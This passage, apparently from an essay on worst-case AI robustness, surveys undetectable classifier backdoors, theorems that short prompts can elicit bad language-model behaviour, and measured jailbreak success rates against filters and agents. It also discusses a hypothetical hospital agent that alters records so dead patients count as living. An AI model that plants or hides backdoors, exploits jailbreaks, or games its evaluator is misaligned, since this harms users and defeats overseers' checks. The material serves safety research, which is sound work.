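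Someone who could read the classifier's weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction prevents this for certain simple kinds of network. The company uses the agreed training method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network, even with complete access to the weights and the training data. Their proofs rely on certain mathematical problems being hard to solve, much as encryption does.

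This makes it harder to certify that a classifier resists small changes to its inputs. Suppose a training method makes classifiers perfectly resistant. If the method allows an undetectable backdoor, a dishonest trainer can return a classifier in which every input has a nearby input that changes the answer, and no efficient test can tell that classifier from a resistant one.

The bank has some defences that don't depend on detection. It could require a proof that the company carried out the training correctly, using random numbers that the bank supplies. But this makes training much more expensive, and it is less useful if the bank also relies on the company to design the training. The bank could train the classifier a little further itself, but the signature backdoors survive this. It could also add random noise to each application, which works only if the bank knows roughly how large the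 company's secret changes are. In a 2025 paper, Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer and others also look for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them.

The proofs cover classifiers, not agents, and the proof that a backdoor can stay undetectable even to someone inspecting the weights covers only simple networks. The proofs also apply to a trainer who controls the training process. Someone who can only add bad examples to the training data has less power, and Goldwasser and colleagues think backdoors planted this way would probably be detectable. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) takes a similar position in its title.

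### A theorem about language models

A language model gives a probability to each possible continuation of a text, so we can treat it as a policy whose history is the text so far. Training can make harmful continuations rare. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, some prompt will still make the model behave badly almost all the time.

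They score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some kind of behaviour, such as politeness. Their main assumption is that the model's distribution over texts is a mixture of two parts, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

It is as if the model chose one of two characters before writing anything, picked the bad one with probability $\alpha$, and stayed in character from then on. A prompt is evidence about which character is writing. By Bayes's rule, after a prompt $s$ the odds in favour of the bad character are

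$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{P}_-(s)}{\mathbb{P}_+(s)}.$$

Two further assumptions are that the bad part's average score stays at or below some negative number $\gamma$ whatever the prompt, and that the two parts never become too similar. More precisely, each additional sentence typical of the bad part raises the logarithm of these odds by more than $\beta$ on average. Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$, and that its length in sentences need only be

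$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right).$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is one in 500 million, $\beta$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. If better training makes the bad part another 500 million times rarer, the required length rises by only two sentences, because it depends on the logarithm of $\alpha$.

Wolf and colleagues also consider common defences. If operators put text before every prompt to encourage good behaviour, the required length grows in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies have a similar effect. If the operators generate $n$ answers and show only the best one, the formula gains a term of $\frac{1}{\beta}\log n$. With $\beta = 10$, choosing the best of a thousand answers adds less than one sentence to the required length.

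The researchers tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, a language model Meta released in 2023. Nobody can extract the bad part of a real model, so they substituted a copy that they had trained to behave badly. They estimated that the original model would start behaving badly after about three sentences, and it did so at roughly that length. A standard protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

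Before safety training, the same model had a $\beta$ about five times smaller. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but more distinct, which would make it easier to bring out deliberately. For example, if training raised $\log(1/\alpha)$ from 10 to 30 and $\beta$ from 4 to 20, the main term in the formula would fall from 2.5 sentences to 1.5.

Critics object that the result depends almost entirely on the mixture assumption. Two models might each begin with a bad sentence one time in a thousand. The first chooses a character at the start and keeps it, so the theorem applies. The second ignores everything written so far and makes a fresh random choice for each sentence, so no prompt can raise its chance of a bad sentence above one in a thousand. Real models don't ignore their prompts, but they may disregard part of a prompt or change character halfway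 through a text, and either could violate the assumption.

Wolf and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by pointing out that any model's distribution can be split into two parts, for instance by which sources of training text each part imitates. But their theorem also requires the bad part to stay bad after every possible prompt, and splitting the training text doesn't guarantee that. They leave more realistic assumptions to future work. The theorem is best understood as explaining how a short prompt could undo a great deal of training, if the model does infer a character from what it reads.

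Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion without this mixture. They divide a prompt into a concept, such as a dangerous device, and a query, the way of asking about it. The adversary can change only the query. They assume that the model can still give harmful answers after safety training, and prove a lower limit on the probability that some query will bring one out. This result, too, depends heavily on its assumption, but the assumption has some experimental support. The proof also led Su and colleagues to a modified training method. In their experiments, it did better than the standard method on every problem in two collections of safety tests, without lowering the model's score on a test of general helpfulness.

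Neither theorem covers an agent that gives the forbidden action a probability of exactly zero. A language model in its basic form never does this, because its formula for computing probabilities gives every possible next word a positive one. Its designers can add a filter that sets some of these probabilities to zero, but then they must be able to recognise forbidden text.

### Agreement and rare states

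An adversary has to find one dangerous input among very many. People who supervise an AI system have much the same problem when they try to make sure that it shares their values everywhere. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies this second problem under ideal conditions. A group of $N$ people and AI systems exchange honest messages, with no adversary, until they approximately agree on the expected value of each of $M$ objectives. The main theorem is that, for some initial beliefs, they must exchange at least on the order of

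$$M N^2 \log(1/\varepsilon)$$

bits, where $\varepsilon$ is the disagreement they will tolerate. This holds even if they are perfectly rational and have unlimited computing power.

Nayebi takes this to show that encoding all human values is inherently intractable. But with 1,000 objectives, ten participants and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives only about 660,000 bits if we ignore constants, which is less than a typical photograph takes up. The number of bits becomes prohibitive when the number of objectives is itself astronomically large, so Nayebi advises agreeing on a small set of values.

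The resources required rise much faster for participants with limited computing power, who have to learn about each other's beliefs by sampling. In one of Nayebi's examples, two such participants with a shared starting point and loose tolerances need about $10^{10^{13}}$ basic operations, far more than there are atoms in the universe. But this is an upper bound for a particular method, so another method might need far fewer.

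A separate proposition gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed. An event with probability $\nu$ usually won't appear until about $1/\nu$ samples have been drawn. Nayebi constructs a task with $D$ states in which two participants' beliefs differ only by about $e^{-D}$, so they need on the order of $e^D$ samples to discover the difference. With 50 states, that is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ samples, which would take more than 160 million years at a million samples per second.

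Nayebi concludes from this that in large state spaces "reward hacking is globally inevitable". Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. The conclusion seems too strong to me. The proposition shows that sampling can miss a rare state, but not that an agent will ever reach that state or do anything wrong there. Each objective gives a score between 0 and 1, so a difference of $e^{-50}$ in beliefs can hardly change anyone's expected score.

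The rare state matters because an adversary would steer the agent into it. If one input in a million makes a system misbehave, 10,000 random tests will miss the problem 99 per cent of the time, but an adversary who knows that input will succeed on the first attempt. To account for this, Nayebi recommends looking for failures in the parts of the state space where they would be most dangerous, instead of covering all of it evenly.

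### What testers have measured

We can't infer from these worst-case results how hard the search is for a particular trained system, but we can measure it with experiments, at least for the search methods people have tried.

The clearest early experiments were in the game of Go. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported training opponents solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The opponents won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They weren't strong Go players and won only because KataGo made serious blunders against them. Human experts learned to beat KataGo the same way without a computer's help.

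KataGo chooses its moves mainly to win and gives less weight to the score margin. A better policy could have won these games, so its losses are outcome violations in a fair environment. People could also find this environment by training, without searching through every possible game.

Training KataGo against the new opponents didn't remove the underlying weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Wang and Gleave, tested three defences: training on hand-constructed positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different kind of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but the researchers then trained new opponents that beat every defended program. The adversary's advantage came from being trained after the defence was fixed, just as it comes from wiring the buttons after reading the agent's policy.

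Language models show a similar difference between attacks the defenders already know and attacks aimed at their defence. Three sets of results from 2025 show roughly how large the difference is.

| Who reported it | What they tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic | 10,000 artificially generated attacks on one model, with and without filters on its inputs and outputs | 86 per cent succeeded without the filters, 4.4 per cent with them |
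| Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues | Attacks adapted to each of 12 published defences | Over 90 per cent succeeded against most of the defences |
| Andy Zou and colleagues | A public competition with 1.8 million attacks on agents built from 22 models | More than 60,000 attacks made an agent break its rules |

The Anthropic filters had fairly small drawbacks. They made the model refuse an extra 0.38 per cent of ordinary requests and increased the computation needed by about 24 per cent. But the 4.4 per cent is the success rate for a fixed collection of attacks. Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues tested also had reported attack success rates close to zero at first, but those rates rose once somebody designed attacks with the defence in mind.

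About one attack in 30 succeeded in the competition, but an adversary needs only one success and can usually try again. If every attempt had an independent one in 30 chance of success, an adversary making 100 attempts would have a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent and some models were much harder to attack than others. Still, Zou and colleagues found that most of the agents broke most of the rules in the test within 10 to 100 attempts.

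Developers have since replaced the models in these tests, and the percentages may be quite different for newer ones. A low percentage is also weaker evidence of safety than a high one is of danger. A successful attack proves that a bad input exists, but testers can't rule one out just because all their attacks failed. For example, the system with the RSA-2048 trigger would pass the same tests.

### Does the worst case matter if nobody is attacking?

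A company that offers a chatbot to millions of people has to expect that some of them will try to make it misbehave. The need for good behaviour on the worst possible input is less obvious for an agent that distributes medicine in a hospital, where nobody wishes it harm, because behaving well on ordinary inputs might be enough.

Some alignment researchers answer that the agent's own planning acts as the adversary. Suppose the agent considers many plans, estimates how many patients each would save, and carries out the plan with the highest estimate. Its estimates are good, but it greatly overestimates one plan in a million, perhaps because that plan changes the hospital's records so that the agent counts dead patients as living. The better the agent is at searching, the more likely it is to choose such a plan. If it compares three plans, it will almost never come across one, but if it compares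 ten million, it will almost certainly find at least one and prefer it to every plan it judges accurately, because its estimate is higher.

On this view, a designer who builds a powerful planner and an imperfect evaluator has built two parts that work against each other. AIXI is an extreme case because it compares all possible policies, including every policy that exploits any difference between the reward it receives and what its designers wanted.

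Other researchers accept the arithmetic but deny that agents have to plan like this. People start from methods that have worked before instead of listing ten million plans and picking whichever looks best. They can also avoid ways of thinking that are likely to mislead them, as a sensible shopper doesn't go looking for the most persuasive advertisement. The worst plan may be among those an agent could consider, but an agent that wants patients to live has no reason to look for plans that merely produce a high estimate, since it uses the estimate only to help save patients.

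The first group replies that an agent needs some measure of success to learn which methods worked. If the measure is wrong, the agent will learn the wrong lesson. Training may not remove the problem either. Suppose the agent finds a plan that its evaluator overestimates, and the designers correct the evaluator. This fixes the error but may not weaken the agent's habit of trying odd plans with high estimates. When the agent meets new situations after training, the evaluator will make new errors, and the habit could lead the agent to plans that exploit them.

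The second group answers that ordinary plans succeed far more often during training, so the habit of trying odd ones should lose influence compared with the habits that save patients. They agree that new situations will cause mistakes. But an agent that makes occasional mistakes in an unfamiliar hospital is much less dangerous than one that searches for the situation where its mistakes are largest.

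Part of the disagreement is about what the agent values. If it values high estimates, a plan that fools the evaluator satisfies its values, and the problem is that the designers gave it the wrong ones, as they did with the agent that used the delusion box. If it values living patients, carrying out the plan is an outcome violation, and the agent caused it through its own search in an environment that nobody designed to be hostile.

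The rest of the disagreement is about which designs are possible. Those who worry about search say they know of no way to build an agent well beyond human ability that doesn't search widely for plans that score well. Those who disagree can point to people, who pursue their goals fairly well while considering only a handful of plans at a time. But people also fall for plans that merely look good, and an agent that plans far better than they do may need a much wider search.
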